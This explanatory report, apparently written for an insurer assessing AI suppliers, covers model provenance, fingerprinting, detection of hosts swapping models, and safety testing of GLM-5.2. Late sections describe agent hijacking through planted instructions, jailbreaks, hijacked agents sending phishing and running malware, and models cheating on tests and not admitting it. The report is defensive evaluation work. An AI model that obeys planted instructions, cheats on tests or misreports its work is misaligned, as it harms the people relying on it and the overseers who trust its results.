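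The signing tools already exist, but Tan and colleagues offer only a design and a plan for evaluating it, with no measurements. They don't yet know how many harmless models such a gate would quarantine. That number matters to a company with a few hundred staff, because someone has to review the quarantined models.

How much an attestation is worth depends on who or what produces it. If the developer's staff write the training record afterwards, it is no better as evidence than a signed model card. If the training system generates and signs the record as it runs, falsifying it requires tampering with that system, which is harder and involves more people. An independent auditor who watched the run would provide still better evidence. But even an accurate record identifies a dataset by name and hash, which don't reveal where its text came from or whether someone planted a trigger in it. Tan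 and colleagues accept that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor.

Training records are also useful in disputes about copying. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents a test based on the fact that language models tend to memorise text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Suppose a developer shuffled its training documents at random and kept a record of the order. If a suspect model also predicts the later documents better, it very probably descends from that training run, because a model trained independently has no connection to the shuffle. The developer can calculate exactly how likely it is that so strong a correlation between document order and predictability would arise by chance.

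Few developers want to publish their training data, so the paper suggests disclosing only part of the training order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The tests are also costly because they require either a lot of text from the suspect model or retraining several models for comparison. The owner of a base model might pay for that before a lawsuit, but the insurer could not run the test on its own.

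### What happens when nobody checks

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied what people do with models of doubtful safety. They started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged by January 2026 for files that can run code when loaded, backdoors in the model's structure, or unsafe operations while running. They searched for these models in public GitHub code, software packages, fine-tuned derivatives, and applications hosted on Hugging Face.

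| Route | Flagged models involved | Where they turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Public code | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives with 22,963 downloads |
| Hosted applications | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One model for classifying sentiment appeared along all four routes. Public code in 449 repositories referred to it, 82 hosted applications used it, and people had fine-tuned it into 24 other models. Only four of those had moved to a file format that cannot run code.

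Nguyen and colleagues also traced how 1,156 program files from 817 repositories handled the flagged models. They found 195 recurring patterns, and none included a check of the model's hash or origin. Programmers either relied on the loading software's default settings or switched off its protections. In 48 cases they explicitly allowed the download to run its own code.

A flag in these figures means that a file could be dangerous, not that an attack took place. The most referenced model is a dummy that Hugging Face uses for testing software. The study also provides little evidence about backdoors, because none of the 289 flagged models whose use it examined most closely was flagged for one. But flagged models are probably more widespread than the table shows, since the searches could not reach companies' private code.

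The study's main lesson for the insurer is that warnings are easily lost. The database attached its warnings to the original models, but someone who installs a package or opens an application does not see them. Only 3,765 of the flagged models (22.2%) had a parent listed on Hugging Face. Some of the others have no parent, and the listings don't show how many have one that was left out. Bills of materials could carry warnings from a parent model to the models derived from it, but Nguyen and colleagues consider both bills of materials and model cards to be at an early stage for security and provenance. Meanwhile, the insurer can refuse file formats that run code and fix the exact version of each model by its hash, both of which take little effort.

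### Inferring ancestry from the model itself

If the records are missing, the insurer may still be able to compare the model with known ones, a technique called fingerprinting. This works because two models that different companies train from scratch start from different random weights and end up with very different ones, even if the models behave alike, whereas fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little. The simplest method treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers and computes the cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

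*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares six fingerprinting methods, all of which need white-box access. The team took seven model families with eight members each, including fine-tuned, merged and quantised versions, and used the two main members of each family as possible ancestors. This gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. The direct comparison of weights used slightly fewer pairs because it cannot handle quantised models. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a match. In a separate trial, the team scored Llama-2-7b against versions of it trained on up to 700 billion further tokens.

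| Method | What it compares | Related pairs matched | Unrelated pairs matched | Score after 700 billion more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights, directly | 91.7% | 0% | 0.51 |
| ICS | Combinations of weights | 93.9% | 0% | 0.02 |
| REEF | Internal numbers at one layer | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| CREF | Internal responses to set concepts | 100% | 97.9% | 1.00 |
| AttnDiff | Shifts in attention between paired prompts | 100% | 71.4% | 0.98 |
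| TrFP | Changes from layer to layer | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

ICS and PCS, the two methods that use weights, never matched unrelated models, but very long retraining weakens them. ICS no longer matched the retrained model to its original, while PCS stayed just above the cut-off, still far from its average of 0.03 for unrelated pairs. REEF, CREF and AttnDiff hold up under retraining but matched most or all of the unrelated pairs. These false matches are partly due to a statistical error. Tang and colleagues applied the usual similarity measure to two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers, and got 0.976 out of 1. A standard correction reduced that to 0.001. Even with the correction, seven separately trained models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against each other, averaging 0.69. Copies of the same seven with random weights averaged 0.46, so training on similar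 text seems to make unrelated models more alike inside.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the older methods, because a cut-off of 0.5 doesn't suit all of them. AttnDiff gave related pairs an average score of 0.99 and unrelated pairs 0.75, so a higher cut-off might separate the two fairly well. A higher cut-off would not solve the problem for REEF, because its scores for related and unrelated pairs overlap. In one case, a model's REEF score was higher with an unrelated model than with its own fine-tuned version.

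TrFP is the method that Tang and colleagues devised. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of internal numbers, h. For 200 test prompts, TrFP measures how strongly each layer l changes that list, relative to its size:

ρ(l) = |h(l+1) − h(l)| / |h(l)|

It also records how ρ changes from one layer to the next and how far h has moved from its starting point, then compares these profiles between models. It made no errors on the 770 pairs. Its scores on merged models were about 0.8, also above the cut-off.

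The method made no errors on 672 pairs of unrelated models, which would normally put its false-match rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But those pairs come from only seven model families, which can form just 21 combinations. If each combination counts as only one independent test, the rate could be as high as about 13%. The method also withstood a deliberate attempt to defeat it only when the evaluators used test prompts they had kept secret.

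### Comparing outputs alone

With black-box access, the insurer can compare only what the models write. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) compare models' answers to multiple-choice questions and look for shared mistakes. Many models will answer a given question correctly, so agreement on the right answer is weak evidence of a common origin. If two models repeatedly pick the same unusual wrong answers, a common origin is a more likely explanation.

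Stemma starts from 3,000 exam questions and keeps 40 that the suspected ancestor gets wrong. For each one, the ancestor must choose the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options, with a clear margin over the next best, and an unrelated model should seldom choose it. The tester then asks the suspect model each question four times, rotating the options, and the score is the share of the 160 answers that match the ancestor's. In one illustration, a fine-tuned version of the ancestor agreed with it on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model agreed on 10. With 40 randomly chosen questions, the figures were 32 and 21.

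Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs of models, again 98 related and 672 unrelated. With the cut-off set so that 1% of unrelated pairs would match by mistake, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs. Four earlier methods found at most 19.4%. Much of that gap came from differences in how the test presented its prompts to the two models. When both models received plain text, the best earlier method found 81.6% and Stemma found 89.8%. When operators had changed the standing instructions or other settings around a model, Stemma found 93.5% of the related pairs.

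What a match means depends on how likely the ancestry was beforehand. If p is the probability of a relationship before the test, then after a match it is

0.878p / (0.878p + 0.01(1 − p)).

Suppose the insurer has read a credible report that its supplier started from a certain public model, and puts the chance that this is true at one in five. A match raises that chance to about 96%. If the insurer instead picked the candidate almost at random, with a one in 100 chance of being right, a match raises the chance only to 47%. If it tests 50 unrelated candidates, the chance of at least one false match is about 40%, assuming the errors are independent.

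*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that tests all the candidates together and returns a set of likely relatives at a chosen confidence level. In an experiment with two true relatives among 50 candidates, the set included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. But no method can return an ancestor that isn't among the candidates, and an outsider can't include a model that its developer never released.

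A match doesn't show which model derives from which, either. The supplier's model may derive from the candidate, the candidate from the supplier's model, or both from a third model. Release dates often settle the question. If there is no match, the insurer has ruled out only the candidates it tried, and with Stemma it would miss about one true relative in eight.

Both studies used models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, made by the same five groups, so their agreement is less reassuring than two independent results would be. Kimi K2.5, the base for Composer 2, has about a trillion parameters. The most heavily retrained model in the TrFP trials had been trained on additional text equal to about a third of its ancestor's, whereas Anysphere reports using roughly three times as much computing on Composer 2 as had gone into the base. Fingerprinting might well have revealed Composer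 2's origin, but these experiments don't establish that it would have.

Zhang and colleagues warn against treating a score as the sole basis for an accusation, and recommend reading it alongside licences, documentation and development records. This is a sensible way for a buyer to use the score. If it shows a match with a model the supplier never mentioned, the insurer can ask about that model, and perhaps read its licence, before signing anything.

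### Ancestry without a shared file

Distillation can pass on a model's abilities without copying any of its weights. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on a very large scale since at least late 2024. The agencies say the six developers extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of requests, breaching the American companies' terms of use and often using intermediaries to hide who was asking. They add that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

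The advisory accepts that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but objects to the scale, the concealment and the breach of terms. It is an accusation by one side in a commercial and political rivalry, and some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both were released after mid-2025, and R1 came out early that year. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed to later versions of V3, so the error may be only in the dates, but a buyer should be careful about relying on any single entry in the list.

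The agencies also say that Moonshot used answers from GPT-4o to train Kimi-K2, the predecessor of K2.5. If that is true, and K2.5 inherited the effects of that training, then Composer 2 is an American product derived partly from another American company's model through a Chinese one. Moonshot's statement that Cursor used Kimi with authorisation is about the weights, not the source of Moonshot's training text.

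Almost none of the evidence discussed so far would reveal that a model was trained on text written by another company's model. The developer's signature would be valid, because the developer did produce the file. Comparing weights would show no link, because the student model's weights were not derived from the teacher's. An attested training record might correctly list a dataset and its hash without mentioning that another company's model wrote the text. Comparing outputs is more promising in principle, since a student can copy its teacher's mistakes. But Zhang and colleagues, like Tang and colleagues, grouped distilled models with the family they were built from, so the high detection rates do not show that either method can link a student to a teacher whose weights it never had. A resemblance could also arise innocently, because the public web contains a lot of text written by popular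 models.

The teacher model's operator has the best evidence of distillation, including account records, payments and the pattern of requests. The insurer can't see this evidence, but it can ask its developer in writing whether the training data included other models' outputs, which models produced them, and under what terms the developer obtained them.

Where a model came from can matter for quality as well as for law. The advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their answers to accounts they suspect of distillation, so that the copies turn out worse. If they do, a company that buys one of those copies could inherit errors that neither it nor the copy's developer knows about.

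## Is the model behind an online service the one that was advertised?

An insurer that downloads a model can check the file's signature and compare its weights with those of known models. An insurer that uses a hosted model receives only replies, and the host may generate some or all of them with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Researchers call this model substitution. A statistical test for it can cost less than a dollar, but most tests need replies from a trusted copy of the advertised model for comparison. Proving which model produced a reply requires the host's cooperation, which the largest providers do not yet offer.

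### Why a host might swap models

In March 2026, a million input tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter cost $5.00 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.05 for the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B (Fang, Feng et al., 2026, *KBF*). Suppose a reseller buys access to Opus at $5.00 and sells it at $5.25. If it secretly sends one request in ten to Qwen, its average cost falls to about $4.50 and its margin rises from $0.25 to about $0.75. A company that hosts an open-weight model itself can save money by quantising it without telling anyone. Some swaps have a more innocent cause, since a host may reroute requests when the advertised model is overloaded (Cai, Shi et al., 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*), but the customer still doesn't get what it paid for.

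In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked whether "shadow APIs" supply the models they advertise. These resellers offer models such as GPT-5 without documenting how they get access, including in countries where the developer does not sell. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints at three of them, each endpoint being one model as offered by one service. Eleven failed a fingerprint check based on how models answer a fixed set of questions. At two resellers, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with only 9 billion parameters.

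Some of the 11 failures may be errors, and the true number of substitutions could be well below 11. One endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini resembled the full GPT-5, which costs more, so the reseller had no obvious reason to make that swap. In the team's own trial, the check wrongly failed about 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model, but it wrongly failed 5 out of 16 when Fang and colleagues ran it on a different set of models.

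The insurer could not tell from one reply which model wrote it. Models choose their words partly at random, so the advertised model would write a slightly different letter each time, and many of a cheaper model's letters could have come from the better one. Asking the model for its name does not help either. When Cai and colleagues instructed three models to call themselves LLaMA, identifying them by their answers became much less reliable. The researchers also turned the randomness off and checked for identical text. No commercial service matched the same model on the researchers' own machines for all 100 prompts, because different hardware and software round numbers differently.

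### Comparing two sets of replies

An auditor therefore needs many replies. The usual procedure is to send the same kinds of request to the suspect service and to a trusted reference, and to ask whether the two sets of replies differ by more than chance would explain. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe what the suspect service returns as a mixture:

Q = (1 − e)P + eR

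P is the distribution of replies from the advertised model, R is the distribution from the substitute, and e is the share of requests that the host diverts. An honest host has e = 0, and a host that has replaced the model entirely has e = 1.

Suppose e is 10% and the auditor sends 200 requests. About 20 replies will come from the substitute, but the auditor does not know which 20. Detecting the substitution depends on how distinctive each of those replies is. Say the auditor looks for an oddity, which Zhang, Zhang and Qin call a "tell", that appears in half of the substitute's replies and in 1% of the advertised model's. An honest service would produce about two tells in 200 replies, and the cheating one about 12. An auditor who reports a substitution at six or more tells would catch the cheating service 98% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest one less than 2% of the time.

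Suppose the substitute is a close relative of the advertised model, and the tell appears in 20% of the substitute's replies and 10% of the advertised model's. The auditor would expect 22 tells from the cheating service and 20 from an honest one. To keep false alarms below 5%, the auditor has to require at least 28 tells before flagging a service, and so catches the cheating one only about 11% of the time.

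The same counts give an estimate of e. If f is the share of tells among the suspect's replies, a the share for the advertised model and q the share for the substitute, then e is roughly (f − a)/(q − a). In the first case, 12 tells in 200 replies give (0.06 − 0.01)/(0.50 − 0.01), or about 10%. If the auditor doesn't know which substitute to suspect, setting q to 1 gives a minimum for e.

The smaller the fraction of requests diverted, e, the more requests an auditor needs to detect the diversion. If the advertised model almost never produces the telltale output, seeing it once is good evidence of diversion, and the number of requests needed grows as 1/e, so halving e doubles it. If both models produce that output fairly often, the auditor has to detect a small shift in a noisy average, and the number grows as 1/e², so halving e quadruples it. A host that diverts few requests to a similar model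 is therefore hard to catch, though it also saves less money.

### The first large audit

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this idea to commercial services in the summer of 2024. Their test compares replies position by position and computes

(average similarity within the reference's replies) + (average similarity within the service's replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

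The result is close to zero when both sets come from the same distribution. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test detected quantisation or watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text) a median of 77.4% of the time. The team then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, all serving one of four Meta Llama models, using Meta's published weights as the reference. Eleven differed from the reference, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

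That result describes models and services from more than two years ago. It also doesn't show that 11 hosts had swapped models, because quantisation, a watermark or a mistake in the settings could have caused the differences. Some differences were large, though. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 was.

Cai and colleagues showed that a host could easily defeat the test by using a substitute model for only some replies. When 20% of replies came from a quantised version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the test did no better than chance.

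### Four methods from 2026

Several teams have since tried to catch smaller diversions or reduce false alarms. The table gives each team's own results.

| Method | What the auditor compares | Detection | False alarms | Cost of one audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBF | Answers to obscure factual questions | 155 of 155 full swaps | 0 of 16 | Up to $0.67 |
| IRIS | "Random" numbers and strings | 85% on average with e = 30% | 1.7% | 80 short requests |
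| API-TAIL | How improbable each reply is under the advertised model | 0% to 100% with e = 10%, median 99% | At most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints | Under $0.16, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a GPU |
| AgentProv | Choices between equivalent tools | 630 of 630 full swaps | 0 of 36, or 1 of 15 with added instructions | Under $1 |

Fang and colleagues' KBF method uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, while a model's guesses about very obscure facts vary each time. KBF uses questions in between, which one model consistently answers the same way, sometimes wrongly, and other models answer differently. The auditor collects a few hundred of these from the official service and measures how often the model's answers change when the questions are repeated. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.3% on 224 questions, and the limit after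 allowing for chance was roughly 4.4%. One reseller's "Sonnet 4.6" gave different answers on 13.4%, far above that limit.

IRIS, the method of Zhang, Zhang and Qin, uses the fact that language models asked for random digits favour some over others, in a pattern that differs between models. A program learns these patterns from the reference and from likely substitutes, then counts signs of them in the suspect's replies. The detection rate in the table excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models because the models in those pairs were too alike to separate reliably. The method also estimated e to within about four percentage points when the substitute was one it had been trained on.

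Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run the advertised model themselves and calculate how improbable it makes each reply. Let s be the surprise of a token, the negative logarithm of its probability, and let H and σ² be the mean and variance of s at that position. The score of a reply is

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

with the sums running over its tokens. A high score means that the reply contains words the advertised model would rarely have chosen. Before counting high scores, the auditor adjusts for temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are, so that the scores in the whole batch centre on zero. This removes most of the effect of an honest host's settings, which shift every reply, and leaves the few odd replies from a substitute. The auditor then counts scores above 3 and compares the count with a limit based on 16 to 19 ordinary ways of running the model.

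Mei and colleagues tested the case worked through above, with 200 requests and 10% of them diverted to a substitute. When the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B and the substitute was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer, they detected the substitution practically every time. When the substitute was the previous Qwen release, they detected it 33% of the time on short replies, or 62% of the time with 400 requests. On longer replies, they detected one host's copy of that release 69% of the time but never detected the copy on the developer's own platform. Even when a quarter of requests went to that copy, they detected it only 7% of the time. An insurer that uses this test should therefore ask which substitutes would be cheap for its host and check the detection rate for those.

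*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for models that act through tools. The auditor offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records which one the model picks. Developers train models to use tools in different ways, so models differ in which tools they prefer. An audit repeats 20 such choices 50 times each. The test is weak when the host diverts only some requests to another model. In trials with two pairs of OpenAI models, it missed the substitution when the host diverted half of the requests.

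The detection rates are not comparable, because two are for complete swaps and the others are for diversions of 30% and 10%. KBF detects partial swaps less reliably. With two rounds of questions, it reaches a 95% detection rate only when e is at least 15% to 55%, depending on the models. API-TAIL is the best documented of the four for small diversions, but only for models whose weights the auditor can run.

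Every team also tested its own method under its own conditions. When Fang and colleagues ran IRIS, it raised false alarms in 4 of 16 honest cases, or 25%, far above the 1.7% that its inventors reported. Fang and colleagues' own method raised none in those 16 cases or in 28 later ones, but with only 44 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. An insurer that audited its host every week with a false-alarm rate of 5% would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It should repeat a failed test with fresh questions before saying anything to the host.

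### When an honest service looks dishonest

Hosts often add a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the customer's request. Even a harmless one, such as "You are a helpful assistant," changes the wording of the model's responses, so a test that compares wording may report a substitution when the model is the same.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect on five open-weight models, changing only the system prompt and not the weights, so every alarm was false. Gao and colleagues' test raised an alarm in 10 of 15 trials (67%), and for three of the five models, a system prompt of a single space was enough to trigger it. RUT, another text-based test, raised 8 false alarms (53%), and AgentProv raised one (7%). Rewording a request seldom changes which tool a model picks.

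Adjusting for temperature does not solve this problem. Mei and colleagues found one host of Qwen3.8-27B that openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. The 26 honest endpoints in the table do not include hosts like this one, so the 6.9% applies only to hosts with fairly ordinary settings. Such hosts may not be typical. Wang and colleagues found that 44% of the 75 OpenRouter endpoints they scanned departed from the model's official template for formatting requests, some of them by adding hidden instructions.

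The cheapest recent test has the same weakness. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. The test takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. For some models, a minor change of settings made a service fail even though it was running the advertised model. The researchers stress that a test based on replies alone cannot distinguish a swapped model from an added search tool or a hidden prompt.

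The insurer can often narrow down the cause. Many services report how many tokens each request contained, so the insurer can compare that number with its own count to see whether the host added any. It can also check which models and prices the failures are concentrated in. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints at six resellers, and six of the seven were Claude models, which were among the most expensive. Seven resellers offered Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. Five failed the test at the low price and one at the higher price. Cost-cutting would produce that pattern, while hidden prompts alone would not obviously do so.

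Passing the fingerprint check also doesn't guarantee that a service performs as well as the original. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash passed the check but answered about 37% of questions correctly on a medical exam, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The resellers may have cut replies short or changed the settings. The insurer cares more about how well the service reads claims files than about which model it uses, so it should test both.

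A host can also try to recognise the audit and send anything that looks like a test question to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. The auditor would then measure an e of zero. Repeated requests for random digits are easy to spot. Fang and colleagues reuse their questions across audits of the same model version, but an auditor can generate a new set and reword the questions as ordinary queries. API-TAIL works on ordinary prompts, so the insurer could send its own letters as prompts from its normal account during working hours.

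### Where the trusted reference comes from

Each of these tests requires P, and how the insurer gets P depends on the seller and the model. If a reseller hosts an open-weight model, the insurer can run the published weights on rented hardware. If a reseller offers a closed model, the insurer can buy a few hundred replies from the developer's official service. Many people use shadow APIs because the official service is unavailable in their country, so the customers who most need this comparison may be unable to make it.

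If the developer hosts its own closed model, there is no independent copy to compare it with. The foreign developer that offered the insurer a cheap model could serve a good version during the trial and a worse one afterwards. The insurer can still compare the service with its own past, which Gao and colleagues suggest as another use of their test. It would save the replies from its acceptance tests in March, send the same requests in November, and compare the two sets. This would reveal a change made after March, but not whether the March model was the one that earned the developer's published test scores. The developer may also change its official service, so a tester who relies on a reference from last spring may wrongly accuse a reseller that has kept up with the latest version.

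### Proving which model is running

A host can offer customers evidence that does not depend on comparing replies. The simplest is a signed receipt naming the model, but customers must still take the host's word for it. If the weights are public, a customer can instead rerun a sample of requests and compare the results closely. Rerunning requires the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, none of which a customer of a closed model has (Song 2026, *FlashProve-Next*).

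Hardware attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. When the host loads the model there, the hardware hashes the model and the software around it, then signs the hash with a key that the chip maker controls. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. The customer's connection also has to end inside the environment, or the host could show a valid signature but answer from another machine.

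Protection slows the model only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia H100, with and without protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection cut output from 971 tokens per second to 943, or about 3%. With one request at a time, it cut output by 15%, but busy hosts seldom run that way.

With attestation, the customer has to trust the chip maker instead of the host. That means trusting that the maker's keys are safe, that the firmware has no serious flaws, and that nobody can extract secrets by measuring things such as timing or power use. Someone also has to inspect the serving software, because its hash can be correct even if the program forwards requests elsewhere.

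The main obstacle is that hosts do not offer protected computing with their models. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon sell it as infrastructure but do not offer it through Vertex AI and Bedrock, their services for hosted models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic do not document any such option. The paper estimates that providers could comply within two or three years if a regulator required protected computing. A design in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) could make adoption easier, because the protected processor only has to check results from an ordinary graphics chip. The customer would still have to trust the protected processor and the checking code.

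Verifiable inference relies on mathematical proof instead of trusted hardware. The host publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights and settings without revealing them. For each reply, the host produces a proof that the committed model generated it, and anyone can check that proof on an ordinary computer. Older systems prove every step of a simplified version of the model, and Song cites one that takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to read the prompt. Song instead checks a random sample of the steps that the real system performed. A proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model still took about seven and a half minutes on a graphics chip, and a 70-billion-parameter model is more than a hundred times larger.

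Sampling also weakens the proof's guarantee. At Song's default settings, a host could skip just under half of the computation for every reply, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. The default limit matters less when a host sends a whole request to a cheaper model, because all of the computation for that reply is then wrong. If the insurer demanded a proof with every reply, a host that diverted 10% of requests would almost certainly fail on each diverted request, however similar the substitute was.

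*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a scheme with much lower overhead, adding only 0.97% to the host's running time on LLaMA2, an open-weight model from 2023. The paper also measures the scheme's resistance to attacks designed to defeat it. These results are useful evidence, but weaker evidence of how well the scheme would resist attacks that nobody has tried.

Neither attestation nor a proof establishes that the committed model is the one advertised. If the foreign developer commits to a weaker model than the one that produced its published test scores, every later proof will still be valid. The insurer can largely avoid this problem by running its acceptance tests on the committed version and writing the commitment into the contract. A valid proof in November would then show that the reply came from the model the insurer tested in March.

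## What can testing show about how a system behaves, and what can it miss?

Knowing that the model running in November is the one it tested in March helps the insurer only if the March tests were good. Tests can measure how often a model makes ordinary mistakes, but they can miss a backdoor or behaviour that disappears when the model detects a test. They also don't cover changes someone makes to the system afterwards.

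### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, finished testing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the method in enough detail for other organisations to copy much of it.

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers with the settings that Z.ai recommends. It used a version with 8 bits per weight instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers. To rule out a set-up mistake that made the model look worse than it is, CAISI reran two public tests for which Z.ai had published scores, one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and one from a mathematics competition (AIME 2026), and got the same results. The match also suggested that using 8 bits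 had barely reduced the model's performance, at least on exam questions.

The insurer should also start by trying to reproduce the foreign developer's scores. If it can't, it may have configured the model badly or received a different model, or the developer may have exaggerated. Any of these would affect every later test. Even small details of the setup can change scores. On mathematics tests, CAISI used Z.ai's instruction telling the model how to lay out its answer, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

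CAISI did not test Z.ai's API or any other company's. It warns that those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A host's filters or standing instructions, for example, can change what the model refuses. CAISI's results therefore apply most directly to an organisation that downloads and runs the same file itself.

### What the scores mean

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with several other models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These are some of the percentage scores:

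| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public) | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench (public) | Build attacks on known flaws in part of a web browser | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

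Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On the science questions it did slightly better than Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored 19 points lower, and CAISI found it significantly weaker there than the older Opus 4.6. Contamination may explain part of the difference. Questions and answers from public tests circulate online, so a developer can train on them without meaning to, whereas CAISI wrote PortBench and has kept it private. But the two tests also measure different skills, and the science test is now so easy for leading models that it hardly separates them. An insurer can build its own private test from its old claims files, since no developer has trained on them.

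To compare models that had taken different tests, CAISI used a method from the design of school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 15 sets of tests. On its published scale, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, which raises a 50% chance of success to about 91%. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The method assumes that a model with more ability is better at everything. A model could rank well overall and still misread handwritten figures, so the ranking can help the insurer draw up a shortlist but can't replace a test on claims files.

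Models can also get a high score without doing the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) checked five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, reached some correct answers by cheating (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). If the insurer leaves a claims handler's old summary in the folder, a model can copy it and score very well. Someone should remove such answers before the test and read a sample of the full records of what the model did.

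### Hijacking and refusals

Agent hijacking means taking over an AI agent by placing instructions in the material it reads. A claimant might hide a line in a repair estimate telling the insurer's agent to approve the payment. CAISI built a simulated office and put attacks in its invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The tests covered four attacker goals and three places to hide the instruction. For each model, CAISI used one set of cases to find the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then measured that attack's success on another set.

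None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that searches for new attacks suited to a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones. So its perfect result against known attacks did not mean it was immune.

GLM-5.2 did much better on hijacking than a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had done earlier. In September 2025 CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a wording that gets a model to ignore its refusals), the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A buyer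 who generalized from those figures to all Chinese models would have misjudged GLM-5.2, at least on hijacking.

CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each in a single message with a plainly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when it worked as an agent on ten tasks that involved building an attack, so its refusals in chat were a poor guide to what it did with tools. CAISI thinks this may be because the agent tasks did not sound malicious. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its refusals, so GLM-5.2 is at least as easy to misuse as CAISI's results suggest.

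The insurer has less reason to care about whether the model would help with cyberattacks than about hijacking, because its clerks are unlikely to ask for malware. But it should check for unwanted refusals, because a model that declines to summarise a claim when the file describes an assault would be a nuisance.

### A smaller test of Kimi K3

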